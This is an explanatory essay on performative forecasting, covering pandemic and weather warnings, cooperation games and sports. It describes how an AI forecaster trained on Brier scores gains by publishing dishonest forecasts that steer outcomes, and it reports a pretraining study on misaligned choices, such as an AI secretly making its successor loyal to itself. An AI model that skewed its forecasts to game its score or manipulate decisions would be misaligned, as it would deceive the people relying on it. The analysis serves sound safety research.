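If *p* is the forecast chance that the rival will speed up, caution is worth 4(1 − *p*) and speeding up is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so caution is better when *p* is below one-third. If both companies have these values and trust the forecasts about each other, both stay cautious when the forecasts are 20% and both speed up when they are 50%. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both be accurate, because the companies would respond to either one by doing what it predicted.

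Now suppose getting ahead of a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Speeding up is then better whatever the rival does, so both companies speed up after any forecast. A forecast of a race would be accurate without having caused the race.

At least one company's stated policy depends on its beliefs about rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Anthropic would delay the model only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". A trusted forecast that rivals were about to catch up might affect that belief, though Anthropic can also judge its lead from the models its rivals release.

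Arun's example also requires the companies to trust the forecast and to learn something from it that they don't already know from watching one another closely. And they must be able to speed up. A shortage of chips would limit how much faster they could train a model, but they could still release a finished one sooner by shortening its safety tests.

### A treaty with a 1% chance

A pessimistic forecast could discourage people from working for an agreement to slow AI development. But Scott Alexander kept supporting a US-China treaty that would use cryptography to verify what data centers were doing, even after AI forecasters put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. He admits in Astral Codex Ten that the forecasts gave him an "uh oh" moment. He didn't give up, partly because AI experts had sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, but he conceded that it looked bad to reject AI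 forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

One supporter's account of his reaction is weak evidence about what donors or diplomats would do. Even if everyone gave up, a 1% chance could fall by at most one percentage point. That could still matter a great deal to people who think the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. To decide whether the campaign is worth supporting, they need to know how much it raises the chance of a treaty, and they can't learn that from a single forecast of 1%.

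### Forecasts that decide which experiments run

AI systems can now propose and run machine learning experiments, but training takes too long for them to test every idea. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict the results. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would make the program worse the other half. Five models then predicted the score after each change, and the researchers analyzed the 269 cases with usable results.

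| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Correct about better or worse | Estimated share of the best idea's gain captured by its top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column measures gains relative to an average idea and assumes that results follow a bell curve. All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, even Opus 5.5 typically predicted only about 1.2.

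Bansal and colleagues note that some research systems already use a language model's judgment to choose which ideas to run in full. The model's forecasts therefore determine which results anyone sees. Suppose 50 of 100 ideas would help, and a forecaster correctly classifies 82% of the good ideas and 82% of the bad ones. The system runs the 50 ideas predicted to help, of which 41 do and 9 don't. It drops the other 50, so nobody discovers that 9 of them would have helped.

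The study contains an example of such a mistake. GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to the dog breed program and predicted that it would make the score worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large fall. When the researchers ran it, the score improved by one standard deviation. A system that relied on either forecast would have rejected the change.

A low forecast for "Will this method set a record by June?" can be self-fulfilling, because a method that nobody tries can't set a record. If software follows the forecast automatically, reach and lead time are practically 1 and elasticity can be very high. Running a random sample of the rejected ideas would reveal some of the forecasting errors. The study tested each idea with a single run of at most 15 minutes, so the models' accuracy could be quite different for large training runs, where developers have the most reason to be selective.

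### Predictions about AI as training data

A prediction that AI will misbehave can also reach AI systems themselves, because developers train language models on text from the internet. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how models behave. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in one version's added documents and well in the other's.

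The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers intended). In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios the artificial documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
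| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to encourage misaligned choices, since removing most of it made them less common. But the extra documents about bad behavior raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and had no effect in scenarios they didn't cover. Documents about good behavior had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios.

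Developers normally give a model further training to make it helpful and safe. After this training, the version trained on the extra documents about bad behavior made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The version trained on documents about good behavior still did best, with 9% misaligned choices against 34% for the ordinary version when the researchers instructed both to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a separate test, however, adding the documents about bad behavior only near the end of the initial training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

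These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also trained each version only once and didn't use the reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. The documents included research papers, news articles and stories in which AIs made particular choices, but they didn't include any forecasts.

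A single forecast is unlikely to have much effect this way. The documents about bad behavior contained about 5.5 billion tokens, as many as 5.5 million 1,000-token articles. The combined discussion of AI is a more plausible influence, since the researchers' filter for such discussion removed about 9% of the ordinary training data.

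## When does a warning prevent the harm it forecasts?

A warning prevents harm when it reaches people in time, they can act on it, and their actions reduce the danger. The clearest evidence comes from US weather forecasts. When forecasts were too mild, more people died and storms did more damage than when equally severe weather was forecast correctly. Epidemic warnings have probably saved lives too, but it is much harder to tell how many.

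A successful warning can look like a bad forecast. Suppose an agency forecasts 1,000 deaths from a flood, most people leave, and 50 die. Someone who sees only the two numbers can't tell whether the warning saved 950 lives or exaggerated the danger.

### Projections and forecasts

A *projection* describes what would happen under stated assumptions, often that nobody responds to the danger, while a *forecast* describes what the forecaster expects to happen, including any response. For example, a modeler may project that an unchecked epidemic would infect a million people, but forecast only 20,000 infections because governments will almost certainly step in. If 20,000 people are then infected, the forecast was right, but the projection remains untested because its assumption never came true.

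Readers often take a projection of what would happen without a response as a prediction of what will happen. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in West Africa. According to CIDRAP's *WHO, CDC sketch varying Ebola projections*, CDC's director played it down as a prediction the same day because it left out the response already under way. Columbia Journalism Review later criticized the media for covering the worst case as though it were quite probable.

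### Ebola in 2014

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, if the trends of late August continued with no further interventions and no changes in behavior such as safer burials. The researchers estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

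The CDC's 2014 Ebola forecast also included a hopeful scenario. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20. In one version, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment began expanding on September 23, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later.

The Press Herald reported about 21,000 cases by mid-January. It would be wrong to credit the forecast's publication with preventing the other half a million cases.

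The projection was very sensitive to its assumptions. Meltzer and colleagues expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, with cases doubling roughly every 20 days. At that rate, 8,000 cases would grow to about 390,000 by January 20, and somewhat more if the faster growth in Liberia continued. If cases doubled every 30 days, they would reach only about 106,000. The model was accurate to within 9% when the researchers checked it against about two weeks of new data, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy over five months. The researchers themselves suggested that projecting only about three months ahead might be better.

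Much of the response also came before the publication or had other causes. The United States and international organizations had already promised help, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as that help arrived. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* reports that new cases leveled off at around 1,000 a week in October and that changes such as safer burials are now credited with checking the outbreak. A report from a US agency is unlikely to have changed burials in Liberian villages within a few weeks.

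The publication may still have helped by keeping pressure on governments to deliver what they had promised. Colin Brown of King's College London told Popular Science, in *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, that nobody really knows what would have happened if the world hadn't stepped up. Measuring the publication's effect would also require knowing how much less the world would have done without it.

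### Covid-19 in March 2020

On March 16, 2020, Imperial College London published projections for Great Britain and the United States by Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The researchers assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behavior, a scenario they called unlikely.

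| Response | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting older people for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: distancing for the whole population, switched on and off over two years, with other measures | 8,700–98,000 |

The range for suppression depends on which measures the government chooses and how early it acts.

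The UK went into lockdown a week later, and more than 150,000 people there died of Covid-19 over the next two years. That toll was higher than in any of the suppression scenarios and lower than under mitigation. But the UK followed neither plan exactly, and vaccines arrived sooner than the researchers had assumed.

The modeling probably influenced the lockdown more than its publication did. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed UK policy in the preceding weeks. They had concluded only a few days before publication that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, after evidence from Italy and the UK doubled their estimate of the demand for intensive care. If they had given these results only to ministers, the UK might well have locked down anyway. Publication could still have persuaded the public to comply or influenced other governments. Many people would also have stayed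 at home without an order or a report, as the researchers expected.

### Same weather, different forecast

A hurricane forecast can affect how many people evacuate, but not where the storm comes ashore. Researchers can therefore compare places that had the same weather after different forecasts. If losses were higher where the forecast was too mild, the likely reason is that people prepared less. This comparison doesn't work for epidemics, because people's reactions change how the disease spreads.

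*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before the storm than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. Before Hurricane Irma, for example, Miami-Dade County was awarded over $13 million, which helped pay for more than 9,500 hours of police overtime.

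The researchers compared counties with similar actual wind and rain. When the forecast wind speed was 10 meters per second too low, damage per county was $220 million higher, or more than $5,500 per person, than after a perfect forecast. They estimate that forecasting improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%.

Ordinary temperature forecasts also save lives. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, combined records of all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the previous day's forecasts. They held the actual temperature constant and measured how deaths over six days changed with the forecast error:

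| Forecast average temperature | Extra deaths per 100,000 people for each 1°C the forecast was too cold | Extra deaths per 100,000 people for each 1°C it was too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0–15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15–30°C | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 | 0.002 |

Only the figures 0.013 and 0.073 are clearly different from zero. Underestimating the heat on hot days was the deadliest error, and overestimating the cold or the heat did not save lives. Shrader and colleagues calculate that halving the errors would prevent 2,200 deaths a year. They also found that people change their plans in response to the forecast. When the forecast for a hot day was 1°C hotter, people spent 40 fewer minutes on leisure and households used slightly more electricity.

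These effects matter a great deal across a country, but they would barely affect a question about one county's death toll. In a county of a million people, a forecast that was 1°C too cold on a very hot day would lead to about 0.7 extra deaths over six days, a period in which about 135 people normally die.

### Cash before a flood

People who receive a warning may be too poor to act on it. In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN's World Food Programme therefore agreed in advance to send money as soon as forecasts showed extreme flooding on the Jamuna River. It paid 23,434 poor households enough for about two weeks' spending on food. The money arrived an average of seven days before the local flood peak. Similar aid had taken 100 days to arrive after the previous year's flood.

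*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 of the households chosen for payment with 2,235 on the same lists that missed out, mostly because they had no working account with the one mobile payment company WFP used. The chosen households were more likely to buy food and to move people and livestock to safety. They were also 62% less likely to recall later that they had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months afterwards, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day.

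The payments weren't randomized, and people in the paid group were slightly better educated. The study also compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much the timing mattered. The money may also have served as a warning.

Randomized trials provide better evidence on timing. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) compared cash paid within days of a flood in Bangladesh and Nepal with the same amount paid months later, and found that the faster payments improved food security and wellbeing. In *Acting before disaster strikes*, Burke, Balana and Clingain found that households in northeast Nigeria that were paid before a flood prepared more and resorted less to harmful ways of coping than those paid after its peak. In these programs, a forecast can change the outcome even if no household reads it, because an agency has agreed to act on it automatically.

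### Why some warnings fail

Some warnings don't reach the people in danger, and others reach them without changing what they do. Among the Bangladeshi households that WFP didn't pay, only 60% reported receiving an early warning, and only 53% did anything to prepare.

Other warnings leave little time to act. An earthquake alert may arrive seconds before the shaking, which is enough time to get under a table but not to leave a tall building. Famines develop over months, so there is usually time to act. Early-warning organizations began warning about Somalia in late 2010, but large-scale aid came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died.

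A sensible warning system has to produce many false alarms. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of losses if a flood comes. Evacuation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. But if the town evacuates each time the chance is 20%, four out of five evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, and residents may stop leaving.

There is some evidence that people respond less to unreliable forecasts. Shrader and colleagues found that temperature forecasts had less effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, although these estimates are imprecise.

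A warning that worked can damage trust in the same way as a false alarm. After a successful response to an epidemic, there is no sign of the deaths it prevented. People who evacuated before a hurricane, by contrast, can see the wrecked houses and know they were right to leave.

### When a warning makes things worse

Warnings can also cause the harm they describe. In September 2021, BP said that a shortage of truck drivers would force it to close some British filling stations. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and within days many stations had run dry, although the country had enough fuel at its refineries.

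A warning of a shortage can empty shelves by leading customers to buy more. If a shop receives and sells 100 packs of pasta a day and has 300 in reserve, it will run out in three days once customers buy twice as much. Similarly, a warning about a weak bank can lead depositors to withdraw so much money that the bank fails, as in Merton's example.

Whether a warning helps depends largely on how one person's precautions affect everyone else. Ebola patients who isolate themselves protect other people. Staying indoors during a heatwave hardly affects anyone else's risk, but hoarding fuel worsens a shortage and emptying a bank account worsens a bank run.

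### Forecasts of whether others will help

Some dangers can be prevented only if enough people contribute, so a forecast of what others will do can determine whether anyone helps. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game. In a small version, ten people each have $100 and can pay $20 towards a flood barrier. If at least five pay, everyone is safe. If fewer pay, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses $100.

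Paying is worthwhile only for someone who expects exactly four others to pay. It then costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of $40. With any other number, the payment makes no difference to the barrier. If everyone trusts a public forecast of who will pay, the results are:

| Forecast | What happens | Is the forecast accurate? | Average amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will pay | Nobody pays | Yes | $60 |
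| Five named people will pay | Those five pay | Yes | $90 |
| Everyone will pay | Nobody pays, because each person thinks the others will be enough | No | $60 |

Here a gloomy forecast is self-fulfilling, while the most optimistic one defeats itself. Two forecasts are accurate, but one leaves people much better off.

A forecaster that cares only about accuracy will usually end up with the worse accurate forecast, which is that nobody pays. Suppose it keeps correcting its forecast to match what people do, like the newspaper in the bank example. If it first names four people as payers, the other six each think they are the missing fifth, so those six pay. The next forecast names six people, everyone decides their money isn't needed, and nobody pays. The forecast then stays at zero and is always right. With ten people, only a first forecast of five payers avoids this outcome. Góis and colleagues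 prove that if the first forecast is chosen at random, the chance that nobody ends up paying approaches 100% as the group grows.

A forecaster's influence is limited by how much people trust it. In the model, people trust a forecast more if it has predicted others' behavior better than their own expectations have. Suppose each person thinks that every other player has an 80% chance of paying. Each would then see only about a 2% chance that exactly four others will pay, so nobody would pay without a forecast. The forecast that names five people persuades them to pay only if they think there is more than about a 49% chance that it is a better guide than their own expectations.

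In simulations with 20 players connected in a network, an AI forecaster trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless few contributors were needed. One trained to increase cooperation led to more, but its forecasts were less accurate. No real people took part, and most people don't calculate so carefully whether their own contribution will be decisive. But the model shows why "nobody will cut emissions" could be a more damaging forecast than "the hurricane will be severe", since a household can board up its windows whatever the neighbors do.

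### Accuracy scores and useful warnings

A forecaster can get a worse score for a warning that saves lives than for one that doesn't. Suppose a government evacuates a valley only when a forecast puts the chance of flood deaths above 50%, and the evacuation cuts the actual chance from 80% to 20%. A forecast of 80% would then score worse, on average, than if the government had ignored it, because the evacuation makes deaths unlikely.

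| Published chance of deaths | Chance after the government's decision | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.520 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.250 |
| 51% | 20% | 0.256 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.520 |

The forecaster gets the best score by publishing 50%, but then nobody evacuates the valley. Publishing 51% would trigger an evacuation and cut the chance of deaths by 60 percentage points, but it would score slightly worse. Publishing 80%, the true risk without an evacuation, would score much worse than either.

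Góis and colleagues describe two views among philosophers about how to judge such forecasts. Some would judge them by their effects, such as a lower death toll. This would reward useful warnings, but someone has to decide which effects are good, and a forecaster rewarded for reducing harm might overstate a preventable risk. Others look for forecasts that remain accurate after people react. In the barrier game, a forecast that nobody will help can meet this standard.

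A forecaster could instead publish two probabilities for the valley, 80% without an evacuation and 20% with one. This gives the government the information it needs, but only one of the two can be scored. If the government evacuates every time, nobody will find out whether the 80% was right. Góis and colleagues add that people may ignore a message with several scenarios because it is too complicated.

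Forecasts of floods and storms are often easier to score when they predict the hazard rather than the harm. The height of the river doesn't depend on whether the government evacuates the valley, so a forecaster loses nothing by predicting it honestly. The government can then estimate the danger to residents and decide whether to move them. There is no equally simple solution for epidemics, because the number of infections depends on how people respond.

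## Which questions can a forecast hardly influence?

Forecasts have practically no influence on most physical events in the near future, or on facts that were fixed before the forecast was published. They probably have little influence on who wins a professional sports match. Careful wording can make many other questions less open to this influence, including some about human decisions.

### A formal definition

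Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if its probabilities are the same whatever forecast anyone publishes. In the simplest case, this means

*P*(*Y* | do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the outcome and *F* is the published forecast. The term "do(*F*)" means that someone sets the forecast to a chosen value, regardless of the evidence. Without this term, even rain would not count as forecast-invariant, because forecasters use evidence such as clouds, so rain is more common after a 90% forecast than after a 10% one. If a forecaster picked the number by rolling dice, rain would be equally common after every forecast, so rain is forecast-invariant.

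The definition covers every possible forecast, so a response slope of zero at one point isn't enough to meet it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which extreme forecasts make an election closer, because supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home. If the candidate would otherwise have a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 50% leaves that chance unchanged and one of 55% barely changes it, but one of 90% lowers it to about 57%.

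Few questions about people have outcomes that a forecast couldn't affect at all. A question counts as insulated if the effect would be tiny, for example if no forecast could move a 70% chance by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Physical events

People can't use a forecast to prevent an eclipse or an earthquake, or to change tomorrow's temperature. But someone can tamper with the thermometer that settles a temperature question, as may have happened in Paris. The result of an eclipse question is harder to fake because millions of people can see the eclipse for themselves.

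Physical questions also become easier for a forecast to influence over long periods if human activity affects the answer. A forecast of severe warming by 2100 might lead governments to cut emissions, which would make the forecast less accurate. Boeken and colleagues give the temperature projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of how to avoid this. The panel publishes separate projections for different levels of emissions, so a cut in emissions doesn't make them wrong.

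### Facts that are already fixed

A published forecast can hardly influence the answer to "Was inflation above 3% last month?", even if the official figure comes out next week, because shops have already charged last month's prices. The same is true of "Who won yesterday's election?" if officials have sealed the ballots but not yet counted them.

People can still change the record of an event after it is over. Statistical agencies revise some figures when late data arrive, and a recount can change an election result. These corrections rarely have anything to do with a forecast, but they give an official under pressure another chance to change the answer. For questions about statistics, question writers can avoid most of this problem by specifying the first published figure.

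The outcome of a trial is settled only when the judge or jury has reached a decision. After the lawyers have finished, jurors who are still deliberating may see commentary on the case or odds on the verdict.

### Can publicity influence a court?

Evidence from France suggests that news can affect the sentences jurors give. IPP's *The impact of the media on court rulings* compares sentences with the previous evening's television news. In courts where jurors sit with professional judges, each story about a crime added an average of 24 days to sentences the next day, and each story about a miscarriage of justice shortened them by 37 days. News about unemployment or natural disasters had no effect. The published study, *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection* (Philippe and Ouss, 2018), reports that sentences were three months longer when the verdict followed coverage of crime.

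The news didn't affect the chance of acquittal, and courts made up only of professional judges showed no effect. A forecast may therefore have less influence on the answer to "Will the defendant go free?" than to "Will the sentence exceed ten years?" Even for the second question, an extra 24 days would change the answer only if the sentence was already very close to ten years.

The evidence on whether publicity affects verdicts is mixed. openDemocracy describes laboratory research in which people who saw a lot of publicity before a trial were more likely to find the defendant guilty. But in real US murder cases, the conviction rate was 79.9% after at least 11 news articles and 79% after none. Cases that attract reporters may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't rule out an effect.

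None of these studies tested forecasts. The French news stories were about other cases, and may have affected jurors by making crime seem more common or more serious. Nobody seems to have measured whether odds on a ruling influence judges. Public concern has been more about betting. According to a July letter from the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), US Supreme Court justices Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett said, when asked about prediction markets, that they understood that an existing ban on profiting from inside information already covered them.

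### Do athletes respond to expectations?

Forecasts have fairly little influence on professional sport because both sides have strong reasons to win whatever the forecast. If a forecast makes one team try harder, its opponents can respond. But athletes usually know who the favorite is, and the evidence suggests that knowing this affects how they play more than who wins.

To measure this effect, researchers have to separate being the favorite from being better. Dai, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in *Quitting When the Going Gets Tough*, did so with 328,515 men's professional tennis matches from 1973 to 2011. They compared players ranked just above their opponents with players ranked just below theirs. A player ranked 100th is hardly any better than one ranked 101st, but is nominally the favorite. Among players who lost the first set, 2.04% of narrow favorites quit during the match, compared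 with 1.72% of narrow underdogs. A laboratory experiment suggested that a bad start embarrasses favorites more than underdogs.

Narrow favorites and underdogs were about equally likely to win. The extra quitting could hardly have changed that, because players who lose the first set go on to win only 18% of the time. Even if those who quit would otherwise have won 18% of the time, the extra quitting would have lowered the narrow favorites' chance of winning these matches by less than 0.1 percentage points. A published forecast could therefore influence the answer to "Will either player quit?" more than the answer to "Who will win?"

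Football players also behave differently when a match goes worse than expected. *Expectations as Reference Points* (Bartling, Brandes and Schunk, 2014) used bookmakers' odds to work out the expected results of 8,232 matches in the top German and English leagues. A team was behind expectations if, for example, it was losing a match it had been favored to win. Such teams received 14% more yellow and red cards per minute than other teams with the same score at the same stage of a match. At the average card rate, that is about one extra card for every six hours spent behind expectations. Their coaches were also more than twice as likely to bring on a more attacking player in any given minute. For favorites, both reactions tended to make the final result worse.

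Bartling and colleagues used the odds to measure players' expectations but didn't show that players read them. A strong team expects to beat a weak one even if nobody publishes a forecast. The same problem affects Diemer and Leeds's *The Point Spread as a Reference Point* (2022). They found that results in NBA basketball were consistent with underdogs judging themselves against the margin by which bookmakers expected the favorite to win.

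A forecast might influence a game through its referees, because no opponent cancels out their reactions. *Study: NBA Refs Are Friendlier To Underdogs In Final Minutes* (Edelstein, 2025) describes an analysis of decisions in the last two minutes of close games. Referees made 23% fewer incorrect calls against visiting underdogs than against favorites, and 42% fewer against home underdogs. The researchers couldn't tell why. Referees might be reacting to expectations, or the two sides might play differently at the end of a game.

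### When the participants never see the forecast

A forecast of how many customers will visit a bakery on Tuesday can't affect that number if neither the baker nor the customers see it. But if a local newspaper reports the forecast, it could change how many people come.

An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows why it matters whether participants see a forecast. In each of five rounds, people chose to take one box or two, then learned what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI always predicted one box for some people and always two for others. People for whom it predicted two boxes increasingly took two, while the other group's choices hardly changed. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions stayed the same.

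Forecasters can avoid influencing the outcome of almost any question by keeping their forecast secret until the question resolves, as long as nobody acts on the forecast in the meantime. This is a good way to test a forecaster, but a secret forecast can't help anyone make a decision.

A public forecast may have little more influence than a secret one if few people notice or believe it. *Price as Focal Point* argues that odds have less influence when they quickly reverse or when other signals dominate. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose about 11 cents after a debate against Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its pre-debate level. After an assassination attempt on Trump, it rose about as much and stayed up. The paper predicts that the second rise influenced donors and party leaders more, but doesn't measure whether it did.

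### Rewording a question

Changing what a question asks about can greatly reduce its exposure:

| More exposed question | Less exposed version | How people could still affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will die in floods this month? | How much rain will fall this month? | By tampering with a rain gauge |
| What will inflation be next year? | What was inflation last month, according to the first official figure? | By altering the figure before its release |
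| How many Covid-19 cases will there be in three months? | How many cases will there be next week? | By getting tested more or less often |
| Will there be many infections? | Will there be many infections if the government orders social distancing? | By changing their behavior regardless of the order |

The shorter deadline in the Covid-19 question limits a forecast's influence because infections take time to appear in the statistics. Boeken and colleagues cite researchers who, for this reason, forecast only a short time ahead, expecting new public health measures to have little effect on the numbers so soon.

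Each rewording also changes what people learn from the forecast. A rainfall forecast doesn't show how many people live beside the river, and last month's inflation figure does little to help someone negotiate next year's wages. Conditional questions are usually closer to what the decision-maker wants to know.

### When only a conditional forecast can be right

Boeken and colleagues give a simple example in which no ordinary forecast can be accurate, as with the hospital that steps in only when the forecast is above 50%. A government orders social distancing if the published chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing it always happens.

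| Published chance of many infections | Government's decision | Actual chance of many infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | No distancing | 100% |
| Above 50% | Distancing | 0% |

The forecaster can solve this by publishing two numbers, a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government compares them and orders distancing, and there are few infections. Both numbers are correct, and both would still have been correct if the government had decided otherwise. In symbols,

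*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*)

where *A* is the government's decision. Once we know the decision, changing the forecast doesn't change the chance of many infections.

This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the government's decision. If a frightening forecast also persuades people to stay at home voluntarily, the chance of an outbreak without a distancing order depends on what the forecaster publishes.

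A subtler problem is that a forecast can change the answer to "Will there be many infections if there is no distancing?" without directly affecting the disease, by changing what the government's decision reveals about hidden information. Suppose the government has a secret hospital report, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Without distancing, the chance of many infections is 30% if the report is good and 90% if it is bad. After a calm forecast, the government never orders distancing, so the chance of many infections is the average of the two, 60%. After a worrying forecast, it orders distancing only if the report is bad, so if there is no distancing, the report must be good and the chance is 30%.

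### Scoring conditional forecasts

Even when a conditional question is insulated, the forecaster may have a reason to lie about the option that nobody chooses. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, adapted here to a business, plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The manager chooses whichever plan has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the manager to plan A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster gives plan A only a 20% chance and honestly gives plan B 25%, the manager chooses plan B. Its results are easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better). Nobody finds out that the forecast for plan A was false, because plan A is never tried.

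*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two forecasters compete, so that one gains exactly as much as the other loses. An easier question then helps both equally, so neither has a reason to influence the manager's choice.

Another approach is to ask what would happen if the forecast had no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI to assume, for example, that its answer will be deleted immediately. In the Covid-19 example, the AI would give a 100% chance of many infections. This is a useful warning, and it remains correct even if the government acts on it. But like a projection of an unchecked epidemic, the published answer can't be tested against what happens, so developers could test such forecasts only by keeping some of them secret. The AI might also give almost any answer if the imagined situation contradicts what it has learned about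 the world.

### The cost of keeping only insulated questions

A forecaster limited to questions its forecasts can hardly influence could still be useful. Farmers can use a rainfall forecast to decide when to plant, and a city can use one to decide whether to evacuate. But such a forecaster couldn't answer many of the questions that governments and companies most need to ask, because the answers depend on people who might read the forecast. Examples include whether a rival will sign a treaty, whether customers will accept a higher price and whether voters will support a reform.

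*We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that the main benefit of a superhuman forecaster would be better decisions, because people could predict the results of their options before choosing. Conditional questions could provide some of this benefit with less risk that the forecast influences the outcome.

Restrictions on what an AI publishes need not apply to what it learns from. An AI can train on any question that is already settled, including past elections and wars, without any risk of changing the result. But excluding all exposed questions from publication would rule out forecasts of preventable deaths, which people publish because they hope to change the outcome.

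## How could training on outcomes teach a forecaster to steer them?

Training rewards a forecaster for steering outcomes only if its published forecasts can change the outcomes used to score it, and some training methods remove the reward even then. Training on questions that are already settled doesn't reward steering, although a capable model might still work out the strategy.

### Two ways to improve a Brier score

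Developers often train AI forecasters by reinforcement learning, in which a model gives answers, a program scores them, and training makes better-scoring answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score for this, so training favored answers with lower Brier scores.

An illustrative model shows how this can reward steering. Let *q* be the fixed point, the forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, and let *p* be the forecast the AI publishes. If the response slope α is constant, the outcome's probability after publication is

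*f*(*p*) = *q* + α(*p* − *q*)

The forecast scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens, which has probability *f*, and *p*² if it doesn't. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is therefore

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term on the right, (*p* − *f*)², is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second, *f*(1 − *f*), is the outcome's uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for something certain. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the inaccuracy, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes, but one with influence can also reduce the uncertainty by pushing the outcome's probability towards 0% or 100%.

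Suppose the fixed point is 30% and the slope is 0.3. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.210, all of it from the outcome's uncertainty. If the AI publishes 15% instead, the chance of the event falls to 25.5%. The forecast's error adds 0.011 to the expected score, but the lower uncertainty subtracts 0.020, so the score improves to 0.201.

To find the best forecast, write *d* for the shift *p* − *q*. The expected score becomes

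*q*(1 − *q*) + α(1 − 2*q*)*d* + (1 − 2α)*d*²

If α is below 1/2, this is lowest when

*d* = −α(1 − 2*q*) / (2(1 − 2α))

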